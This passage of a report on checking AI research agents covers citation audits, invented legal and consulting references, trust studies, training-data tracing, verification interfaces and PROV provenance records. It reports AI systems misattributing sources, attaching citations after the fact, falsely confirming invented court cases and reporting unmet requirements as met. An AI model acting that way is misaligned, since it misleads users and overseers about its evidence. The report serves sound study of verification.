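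The aquarium's own price page is enough to confirm a ticket price, so the teacher doesn't need several independent sources. Independent sources matter more for questions that no single source can settle, such as whether a medical treatment works.

### How often citations fail

Several audits have made some of these checks on a large scale. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether links opened in answers from ten models and research agents released in 2024 and 2025. It counted a link as hallucinated if the link failed to open and the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these links may once have worked.

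*OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents and reports separately whether the cited record existed and whether it supported the claim. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

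In the largest audit, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and produced 761,495 citations that the researchers could evaluate. A language model graded how faithfully each sentence reflected its source and whether that type of source suited the subject. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

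In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Link does not open and has no archived copy | 3–13% of links, depending on the model |
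| *OpenBioRQ* | Record does not exist | 0.7% of citations |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Record exists but does not support the claim | 15.9% of existing records |
| Onweller and colleagues | Page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain | 23–61% of claims, depending on the frontier model |
| Seo and colleagues | Sentence distorts the source or invents its content | 30.6% of citations |
| Seo and colleagues | Type of source does not suit the subject | 27.1% of citations |
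| EBU and BBC | Serious problem with sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31% of answers |

The rates are not directly comparable because the audits used different questions and definitions, but each audit shows that a working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, every link from GPT-5.4 opened and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 47.7% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 76.8%.

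Some of these failures may reflect a strict method. When a link came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues treated it as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the judge model was uncertain. Seo and colleagues used a different judge and a five-level scale, and still found that nearly a third of citations misrepresented their source.

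An agent that searches more does not necessarily cite more accurately, and the number of links is a poor guide to their quality. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained just as likely to open and to be on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had retrieved. Seo and colleagues found a different pattern in ordinary answers, where citations were somewhat more faithful when an answer contained more of them, but came more often from unsuitable sources.

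A model can do well on credibility and badly on support, or the reverse. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were of an unsuitable type. Differences between providers accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, so switching to another model from the same company may not change much. The suitability score covers only the type of source, so a careful medical blog gets the same low score as a careless one.

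In the broadcasters' study, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The study tested 2025 versions of the assistants. Its judges had a stake in the outcome because they worked for news organisations whose reporting the assistants draw on.

Dead links are the easiest of these faults to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of links that failed to open fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links. Most of these probably worked, but many were behind paywalls or on sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

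### Pages the system never opened

Users can rarely tell from a citation whether the system read the page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that five research systems mostly cited pages that appeared in their search results but that they had not opened. Search results can contain much of a page's text, so the systems may still have read what they cited. Anthropic's search tool returns this text in encrypted form, so the researchers could not tell how much of each page the model had received. Google's Gemini Deep Research returns only the report and its links, so outsiders cannot inspect its browsing steps.

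The log a provider supplies may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the pages that systems consulted with the pages they cited, and warns that some providers, OpenAI in particular, seem to return only a subset of the relevant pages visited. A page missing from such a log may still have influenced the answer. To check where an answer came from, users need a full list of visited pages, recorded by the software. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark that requires such a list and, where a task asks for links, confirms that each one appears in the agent's browsing history.

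A system can also cite a page it was given without having used it. Researchers call it post-rationalisation when a model writes a claim from what it already knows and then attaches a source that happens to fit. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) gave a model five passages per question and found this in roughly one cited sentence in seven. Three search agents trained from the same model to give correct answers did no better. Such a claim may be true and the source may support it, but the citation does not show where the claim came from.

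Where a ticket price came from hardly matters as long as the cited page is current and states the right price. The origin of information matters more when someone wants to know what an answer depends on, for example after a publisher withdraws one of the cited studies.

### What citations do to trust

Citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy even if nobody checks them. In a 2025 AAAI conference paper, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had about 300 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other participants' questions.

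In one study, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Even the valid citations did not show where an answer had come from, because ChatGPT wrote the answer first and the researchers then searched Google for pages that matched it.

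Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and they trusted those 193 less. This is a correlation, so doubt may have led people to check, or what they saw may have lowered their trust. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Irrelevant links apparently stopped raising trust once someone looked at them, although there were few such cases.

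Random and valid citations looked identical until someone hovered over them. The lower trust in random citations must therefore have come either from people who hovered, perhaps because one irrelevant link made them wary of later answers, or from chance differences between the groups.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine set questions, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Adding references to the same text raised trust by 0.091 points, a statistically significant but very small increase.

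In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by 0.021 points, a change not distinguishable from zero. Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page than those who did not, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed the bad links. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. However, the experiment shows only that people overlook one bad link among good ones. The study by Ding and colleagues, in which all the links were random, suggests that people do react if they check the links and find nothing relevant.

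Both experiments ran in early 2024 and measured trust, not whether people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The participants had little to lose by believing a wrong answer. Someone about to spend a school's money might check more often.

### Invented references in a court and a government report

Professionals with far more at stake have also failed to check their sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. The airline's lawyers could not find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and got the answer that it was, and that the others were in the standard legal databases. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. In his order, he criticised them for filing the decisions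 and for standing by them after others had questioned whether they existed.

The lawyer asked whether the references existed, but he asked the system that had produced them. Searching a legal database would have given him independent evidence, although a missing result does not prove that a citation is fabricated. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes an AI agent that could not find an unpublished decision on CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The agent searched the wider web and found a federal court filing that quoted the decision, so it correctly declined to call the citation fabricated.

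In the second case, the Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an IT system that applies automatic penalties to people on welfare. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the published report contained references to nonexistent academic work and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee and disclosed in a corrected version of the report that it had used a generative AI system.

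Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. The report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. A reader who didn't know her work would have had to look up the references one by one. The government department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. If so, the recommendations had never depended on the invented references, but readers of the original could not have known that.

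Invented references also appear in research papers. According to *MuninAI* (2026), one large audit estimated that the preprints and journal articles of 2025 contained around 146,000 hallucinated citations. Other authors may copy these references, and a search for an invented title will then find papers that cite it.

### Leaving the page

Many people judge a source's credibility by studying the page itself. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019) studied how ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the site, where an official-looking logo or domain name could mislead them. The fact-checkers soon left it and searched in new tabs for what others said about the organisation behind it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.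 The fact-checkers reached sounder conclusions in a fraction of the time.

The teacher could do the same with the travel guide. Searching for the company that runs it might reveal that the company sells tickets, which the guide's price page is unlikely to mention. This takes a minute or two, and can be easier to start if the interface shows the pages an agent used. But lateral reading helps only if the other pages are independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that newsrooms with a two-source rule count independent sources rather than publications, because many outlets reprint the same agency story. It also cites earlier work in which models preferred institutional sources until a less credible source's claim appeared several times.

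Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that agents, too, need to read laterally, because a website can mislead them without hidden instructions. For example, a seller could offer a ticket for £100 and falsely promise to refund 90% of the price later. The agent can't detect the lie from the text alone, so it needs outside evidence about the offer and the seller.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. With neither a fact-check nor a warning, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. A fact-check of the document's claim helped, but a warning about the source's background helped more for every model. GPT-4.1 passed on 90% of the documents with neither, 45% with a fact-check, 25% with a warning and 6.7% with both.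 These rates cover only misleading documents, so they don't show how often a warning would lead a model to reject a sound one.

There is little research on whether an agent can explain why it trusted one source over another. Schlichtkrull's list of gaps in the field includes explaining why a system judged a source unreliable or retrieved one document instead of another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give to a piece of evidence, even when nothing confirms that the evidence came from that source. An agent might therefore say that it trusted a price because it was official, when it had only seen the price labelled "official".

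Such an explanation is also given after the fact, so it has the same weaknesses as any other after-the-fact account. The teacher would learn more by asking the agent which sources disagreed with the one it used, and what evidence it had found outside each page about that page's reliability. The teacher can then open any page the agent names.

### Checking the data behind an analysis

A data analysis needs the same five checks, but a link to a dataset leaves more questions unanswered than a link to a web page. The user also needs to know who collected the data and why, which version the agent used, which filters it applied and which records it left out.

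Suppose an agent reports that absences at the teacher's school rose by 8% last year and links to the education authority's attendance page. The authority is a credible source, and the agent did download a file from that page. But the file may contain provisional figures from July that the authority corrected in October. The agent may also have kept only full-time pupils, then excluded those with missing records. If these steps reduced the file from 1,000 pupils to 900 and then to 720, the result leaves out a fifth of the full-time pupils, possibly those with the most absences.

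A simple record would show most of this by listing the file's name, version and download date, and the number of rows before and after each step. The user could then ask about any step that removed more rows than expected. The order of the steps can also matter, for instance if the agent calculated a school average before excluding pupils. When the written account leaves such details unclear, the user can often find them in the code, as with the social science replications in the previous section.

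### When the answer came from training

If the execution log shows no search and the user supplied no documents, the information came from training, and there is no visited page to check. The model cannot look up where it learned something, because training adjusts its parameters without storing a source for each fact. If it adds a reference, it generates that reference the same way as the rest of the answer.

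For a few models, users can search the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their full training data. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace finds every passage in an answer that also appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. To pick out the most distinctive passages, it scores each one by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long passages with rare words score lowest. It keeps the lowest-scoring passages, and the number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.

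OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten training documents for each highlighted passage, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and shows them beside the text. This takes about 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found those words in the training data, and the user could open the document and, for most web pages, find the original address.

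A match of this kind doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. The same sentence may appear in many documents, and the model could have learned the fact from documents that phrase it differently. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. The training data also contains errors, so a false statement can match it exactly.

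The lack of a match also proves little about where the information came from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. In longer snippets, the new names broke up the matching text, and the true source no longer came first in the results.

Matches can also occur in less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's responses to moral questions. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision.

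To show that a document caused an answer, researchers would have to know what the model would have written without that document. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test that comes closer to showing causation. Researchers train an existing language model further on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after that training, and test whether a tracing method can find the abstracts responsible. Liu and colleagues note that established methods for estimating the influence of individual training examples need too much computation for trillions of tokens.

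Most users can't search the training data because the companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish it. They are better off asking the system to run a search. *MagTrace* (2026) compared answers from memory with answers that used a search, on questions about magnetic materials. It scored them on whether the cited papers existed, met the study's criteria and supported the claim. Answers from memory scored 0.425, those using a single search scored 0.812, and those from a full research agent scored 0.867. When a cited paper existed and its abstract was available, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of citations from memory, 5% of those from a single search and 7% of those from the agent.

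## Which explanations and displays help people find errors?

Even when a research agent cites real papers, some of them contradict its claims. A user could open every paper, but would usually find nothing wrong and might spend more time on checking than an error would have cost. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that the result contains an error, the probability *d* that the check would detect it, the loss *L* if nobody notices it, and the cost *c* of the check. On average, a check pays if

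*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a report has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, a check would catch 60% of such errors, and an unnoticed error would waste five hours. The check saves 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.3 hours on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 18 minutes. If it wrongly flags 10% of sound reports, and each false alarm takes 30 minutes to clear up, this limit falls by 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.7 minutes.

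A report can still be wrong after a check finds nothing. Of 1,000 such reports, 100 contain an error. Ignoring false alarms, the check catches 60 and passes the other 40 along with 900 sound reports, so 4.3% of the reports that pass are still wrong. A second check that is just as good and doesn't miss the same errors would be worth less than 8 minutes.

A display can help by making checks faster or more likely to catch an error. It can also do harm by making a result look more reliable than it is, because the user may then stop checking too early. Experiments on displays therefore need to measure how long people take, what errors they catch and how confident they are.

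The formula also affects what should count as overreliance. A user who sensibly skips a check that takes too much effort may accept a wrong result, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is clear. In their example, an AI gives the same forecast for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender was right to rely on the AI for the first loan and wrong to do so for the second. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, which they call strategy-graded reliance. Experiments commonly use the outcome-graded measure, so their figures for overreliance can include some reasonable decisions to accept the AI's answer.

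### Explanations that make an answer easy to verify

Fok and Weld's main claim is that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has any route from the entrance to the exit. If it just answers yes, the person has to believe it or solve the maze. If it also draws a route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding one. This check can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because another route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

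Most explanations that researchers have tested do not work like this. An AI that classifies film reviews may highlight the words that most influenced it. In Fok and Weld's example, it wrongly calls a review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but users have to read the rest of the review to learn that it ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting works better for factual questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer.

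Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments to see when explanations led to complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In 24 cases, the explanation did not help people verify the answer, and teams reached complementary performance in only three. In those three, teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence reached it too. In the other five cases, the explanation did help people verify the answer, and teams reached complementary performance every time. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so the link between verification and complementary performance may look stronger than it would have with blind classification.

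In theory, verifiable explanations can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Suppose an AI labels only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people tell for certain when it is right. Someone who labels 80% of images correctly without help can accept the AI's correct answers and label the other images themselves, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. This is only two percentage points better than working without the AI, and the person has to check nine wrong answers for every right one.

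An answer is harder to verify when the question is which option is best. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to name which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. They expect that drawing the route to that exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would make the answer easy to verify. The teacher's ticket price poses a similar problem, because a link that confirms the resident price does not show the non-resident price.

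On this view, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether the user can verify the answer with it. Even an invented justification is good enough for deciding whether to accept the answer if it points to the right sentence on the right page. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. The claim also holds only if the user knows what a correct answer looks like. If the teacher has not thought about residency, an explanation that includes the agent's real assumption helps the teacher see what to verify.

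### Effort, rewards and thinking first

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check more when checking is easier. They suspected that explanations had often failed to help in earlier studies because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, the route it gave as an explanation went through a wall.

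In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the route highlighted. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Highlighting the route made no notable difference in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. It also raised accuracy in the largest mazes, although this comparison was exploratory.

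The other experiments varied the explanation and the reward. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, such as a highlighted line instead of written directions ("left, up, right"). People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. The formula would predict these results if people weigh effort against reward, even roughly.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault and anyone can recognise a wall. The steps an agent takes to a wrong answer may all look right, as in the teacher's case. The experiments show that people check more when checking is easy and worthwhile, but agents can't always give an explanation that makes it easy.

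Another approach is to make people think before they rely on the AI. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to do this, called cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait for the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these interventions made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also less likely to accept right ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so users' ratings are a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch.

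### Summaries of an agent's run

Checking an agent's run takes far longer than checking a maze. In the study behind *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people each examined three web-agent runs, using screen recordings and a list of the steps. They needed about 15 minutes to find what had gone wrong and another 15 to write advice for the agent, even though they knew from the start that every run had failed.

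In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked for a shorter display. After people using the original trace had missed errors in the aquarium task, the researchers designed three summaries:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- The citation display justified the answer in a short text, with links from key phrases to screenshots.
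- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick for each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so the study tested the designs and not a program's ability to generate the summaries. Twelve people judged finished runs with each display and could also open the original trace.

| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
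|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

The gap between the flowchart and the specification is only six judgements on wrong outputs. Each display also had its own tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the errors were to spot. But the participants' comments suggest that the displays did make a difference. One said that the flowchart helped in finding an error only if a step revealed a faulty overall assumption. Another ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other summaries made the results seem more reliable than they were.

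Evidence could also reassure people too easily. One participant accepted a wrong output because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed some of the information, for example by not opening all the screenshots for a claim.

The specification took the longest to use, partly because it separated the requirements from the account of what happened during the run. Participants went back to the original trace eight times when using the specification, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using the citations. On average, participants liked the original trace least, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

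Whether the specification is worth the extra time depends on how serious an error would be. Participants took 134 seconds longer with it than with the flowchart and caught 26 percentage points more of the errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the extra time is worthwhile only when an unnoticed error would lose the user more than 134 / (0.1 × 0.26) seconds, or about 86 minutes. The study is small, so that figure is only an illustration, but one display is unlikely to suit both a restaurant search and a tax return because the consequences of an error differ so much.

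### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the original trace. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot, and icons showed whether each requirement was met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this design and four with the original trace. The runs came from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and half of the outputs were wrong.

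The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly identified a wrong output, they took 41 seconds less with the new design. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so *g* was −0.65 after the correction. The effect on accuracy was only 0.18. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new design, with a *g* of 0.85.

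The paper's averages also reveal how many outputs of each kind people judged correctly:

| | Original trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong output | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

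Participants caught the same number of errors with the new design as with the original trace. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a correct output with the new design.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong output were less confident than people who accepted a right one. With the new design, the two groups were about equally confident, so users' doubts would no longer have helped them decide which outputs to recheck.

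These estimates are imprecise. The interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers based the display on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A summary of this kind repeats the agent's mistakes but looks like the result of an inspection. Participants also tended to check the parts where a right answer was easy to recognise, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

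### Reopening the pages the agent used

An interface can reopen a page the agent visited instead of summarising what the agent did there. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to do this for web agents. Only about a quarter of the steps in their 96 runs were evidence for the answer, so HANSEL first has to find the pages with that evidence.

It converts the execution log into a standard sequence of steps, each recording what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the page's address. Consecutive steps at the same address form one page. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the request, the final answer and these pages, then picks out the pages and passages that contributed to the answer. The model is instructed to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans. This keeps the display short but hides options the agent tried and dropped, which a tool like Atlas would keep.

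HANSEL then opens the selected pages in live browser windows. It replays the agent's clicks, typing, scrolling and filters to restore each page to the state the agent had reached, and highlights the relevant passages in red. In one example, an agent that was supposed to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park instead. The user could correct the location on the restored page and keep the student filter and the sort order. Similarly, the teacher could change "resident" to "non-resident" on a ticket page and see the new price. But the live page shows current prices, which may differ from those the agent saw.

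The researchers compared HANSEL's selections with their own labels. HANSEL selected 227 of the 497 pages, and about 182 of these were among the 211 that the researchers had labelled as evidence. Precision, the share of selected pages that were evidence, was 80.2%. Recall, the share of evidence pages that HANSEL selected, was 86.3%. The 45 or so unnecessary pages waste some of the user's time. The 29 or so missing pages are a more serious problem, because nothing on the screen shows that they are missing.

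An empty display can still be informative. One agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from general knowledge, without relying on any page, so HANSEL would have no evidence to show. The empty display would alert the user that the answer needs an independent check.

Fourteen people then used HANSEL for four tasks and a more conventional interface for four others. The conventional interface showed the agent's answer, links to its sources and a step-by-step record. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer to each task. In the 88 attempts that ended with a right answer, participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the conventional interface. The difference was nearly the same across all 112 attempts, so excluding the failed attempts does not explain it.

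Participants submitted the right answer in 82.1% of attempts with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain. When the agent was wrong, the figures were 67.9% and 60.7%. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Some participants used the restored pages to check the answer independently, while others checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected but not whether those steps were correct.

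HANSEL and the new design by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues both seem to have made checking faster and people more confident, but neither study showed that people caught more errors. If a faster check catches as many errors, it is still useful because it is worth doing in more cases. But users may take their extra confidence as a sign that the check has become more thorough.

### Checking the plan before the agent starts

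An error usually does the least harm if it is caught before the agent acts on it, which is a reason to check the plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The six tasks included booking flights and making credit card payments. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct individual actions while the agent worked, some could do both and some could do neither.

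Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. On a five-point scale, plans averaged 3.8 when users could not edit them, and 3.6 or 3.7 when they could. Three of the tasks started with a perfect plan that editing could only make worse. On one of these, the agent got the right result in 89–95% of cases with the original plan and in 75–82% when users could edit it.

Editing did help with a plan that combined two actions in one step, which caused the agent to miss a transaction. Nobody got the right result with the original plan, but 10–13% of the people who could edit it did. As with challenging an answer, editing improves results overall only if the repairs to bad plans outweigh the damage to good ones.

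People also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. In the study by He and colleagues, a person's trust counted as calibrated when it matched the quality of the plan. On the three tasks that started with a flawed plan, only 3–27% of people had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the group. On the three with a perfect plan, 75–97% did. Most people trusted the plan either way, and being able to edit it did not make them better judges. The researchers suggest that the flawed plans looked plausible enough to mislead people. Taking part in the planning was also more mentally demanding.

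Some errors can't be found in a plan. In one task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions got the right result in 22–23% of cases, compared with 3–6% for the others. They did better because they could intervene where the error occurred, although most still missed it. A plan to look up the aquarium's prices, add them up and buy the tickets would also have looked fine to the teacher, because the question of residency came up only on the ticket page.

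### Inspecting the process or testing the outcome

A good test of the outcome works regardless of what the agent did or how well it explains itself. If an agent adds up a year's invoices and the total matches the accounts, for example, the user learns little more from reading its log. Inspecting the process takes longer and can mislead. A process that looks sensible can produce a wrong answer, as it often did for people using the flowchart. Fok and Weld point out that a faulty explanation can accompany a right answer. A user who rejects the answer because of the explanation has to start again and may end up with a worse one.

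But as the teacher's case shows, a test covers only what somebody thought to test. Testing the outcome is also a poor way to find what is missing. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues received five of the six relevant tuna recipes. Checking those five would have found no fault, but a record of the pages the agent opened could show where it had stopped looking. In the last study, a participant complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. And an agent that can buy, send or delete things may produce the correct result and also do something it shouldn't.

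It therefore makes sense to test the outcome first when that is quick, and then to inspect the process for what the tests miss. Liu and colleagues' ReUseIt does some of this checking during the run. It has an agent attempt a task and variations of it several times, then uses the successes and failures to write checks for later runs. One check might confirm that a flight search is set to "one-way" before the agent continues. Users can then look at a few important page states instead of watching a replay. These checks, together with their recovery steps, raised the agent's success rate on fifteen repetitive tasks from 24.2% to 70.1%. However, the method relies on recognising failures. An attempt that bought resident tickets would probably have passed as a success, so it would not have led to a check on residency.

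Users can write some checks themselves before they see the result, when the agent's work has not yet shaped their expectations. The teacher could easily have written "within budget" and "from the official website", but would probably have added "valid for children from another state" only if a list of the agent's assumptions had prompted it.

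## How can a system's decision history be reconstructed?

An agent can list its own assumptions, but it may leave out the ones it never noticed. Assumptions can also be found by reconstructing a decision history from the records of the agent's run. This history shows the choices the agent made, the other options it had, any reasons it wrote down, and the outputs that depended on each choice. The execution log contains much of this information, but in chronological order, so the entry where the teacher's agent opened the ticket page may be hundreds of lines from the entry where it added up the prices, with nothing to connect them.

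### A common language for provenance

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) released PROV, a web standard for describing where things come from. Its data model, *PROV-DM*, describes things in terms of entities, activities and agents. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for writing such records, an entity can be a file, a physical object or an idea, as long as some of its features are fixed. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as when someone edits a document. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the teacher is an agent too.

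Gil and Miles (2013) explain in *PROV Model Primer* how the parts of a provenance record relate, using a story about a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The record shows that one activity combined a government dataset with a list of regions, and another drew the chart from the combined data. A man called Derek carried out both activities on behalf of a chart company. The blogger can therefore look for the error in the dataset, the list of regions or either activity, and can ask Derek about it.

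The same relations can describe the teacher's ticket price. With the invented prices used earlier, 50 resident children at $10 and 6 adults at $20 cost $620 off-peak. Each row of the table represents one or more arrows of the same kind in a small graph.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Total of $620 | *wasGeneratedBy* | Adding up the tickets |
| Adding up the tickets | *used* | Resident child price, adult price, teacher's request |
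| Resident child price, adult price | *wasGeneratedBy* | Choosing the prices |
| Choosing the prices | *used* | Ticket page as it stood that morning, teacher's request |
| Ticket page | *wasAttributedTo* | Aquarium |
| Choosing the prices, adding up the tickets | *wasAssociatedWith* | AI agent |
| AI agent | *actedOnBehalfOf* | Teacher |

The arrows point from later things to earlier ones, so the teacher can start at the total and work backwards. From the total, the teacher follows two arrows to reach the words "resident child price". The relation *wasDerivedFrom* could link the total directly to that price.

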